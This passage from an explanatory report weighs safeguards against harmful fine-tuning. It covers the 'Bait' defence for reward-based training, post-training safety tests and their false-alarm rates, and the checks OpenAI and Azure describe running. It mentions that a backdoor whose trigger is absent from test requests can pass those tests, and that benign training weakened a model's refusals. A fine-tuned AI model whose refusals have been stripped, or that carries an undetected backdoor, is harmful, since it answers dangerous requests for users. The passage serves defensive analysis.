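The honest tasks in these experiments all had answers that a simple program could mark right or wrong. Tasks with graded scores could cause more trouble, because a bait answer might outscore the model's answers by chance, and the provider would then reverse the scores and train the model away from what the customer wanted. Training to reduce needless refusals, which can also weaken necessary ones, might run into the same problem if an honest reward for answering borderline questions also favoured the bait. In such cases, pausing the job and asking the customer may be safer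 than silently reversing the scores.

Huang and colleagues ran these tests on their own system because Tinker's customers can't change how it generates answers or updates weights, so a fine-tuning service would have to add Bait itself. The paper compares Bait only with no defence, so it doesn't show whether Bait protects a model better than TokenBuncher does.

### Testing the trained model

A provider can give the finished model dangerous requests and count how many it answers. This test works for every kind of training because it measures the model's behaviour, whatever caused it. It can also catch accidental damage. In 2023, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on everyday instructions weakened its refusals, even though the data contained nothing for a content filter to find.

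A test with 100 requests in each of 13 categories needs 1,300 answers, about 5% of the 25,600 that Llama 3 wrote during Liu and colleagues' main harmful-reward run. However, the test could easily take more compute than an SFT run on ten examples.

False alarms may matter more to customers. If each of 13 categories had a 1% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, and the errors were independent, 12% of safe models would fail at least one category. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model had failed the safety tests after training on data and settings that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Data checks can cause similar trouble. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported that the fine-tuning service had refused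 a file as unsafe after OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged hardly anything in it. These unverified accounts from individual customers don't show how common such errors are.

The test also happens only after somebody has paid for the training, and it measures only how the model responds to the requests in the test. It may miss a backdoor if none of those requests includes the trigger. Checks on the data and the reward are therefore useful even when the provider tests every model.

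### What providers say they do

OpenAI tests each model after fine-tuning in 13 safety categories, including violence, hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. As of June 2026, OpenAI was winding down its fine-tuning platform and had closed it to new users, though existing users could start training jobs for some months more.

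Those details come from the SFT guide, but OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. That should include models trained with DPO and RL, both listed in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a technical reference from May 2026. For RL, the customer submits a "grader" as part of the job's settings. OpenAI therefore receives the scoring rule and can inspect it before training starts, which isn't possible when a customer's own computers return only scores. For DPO, the customer can set β, so OpenAI can't rely on a strong KL penalty to keep the model close to its safety-tuned starting point.

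In March 2025, Microsoft described how its Azure cloud service checks fine-tuning jobs before and after training. Azure screens the training data automatically and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It reports the types of harm it found and doesn't charge for the failed job. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before making it available for deployment.

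None of these checks applies when someone downloads open weights and trains the model privately. The only protection then is whatever the developer built into the model before release.
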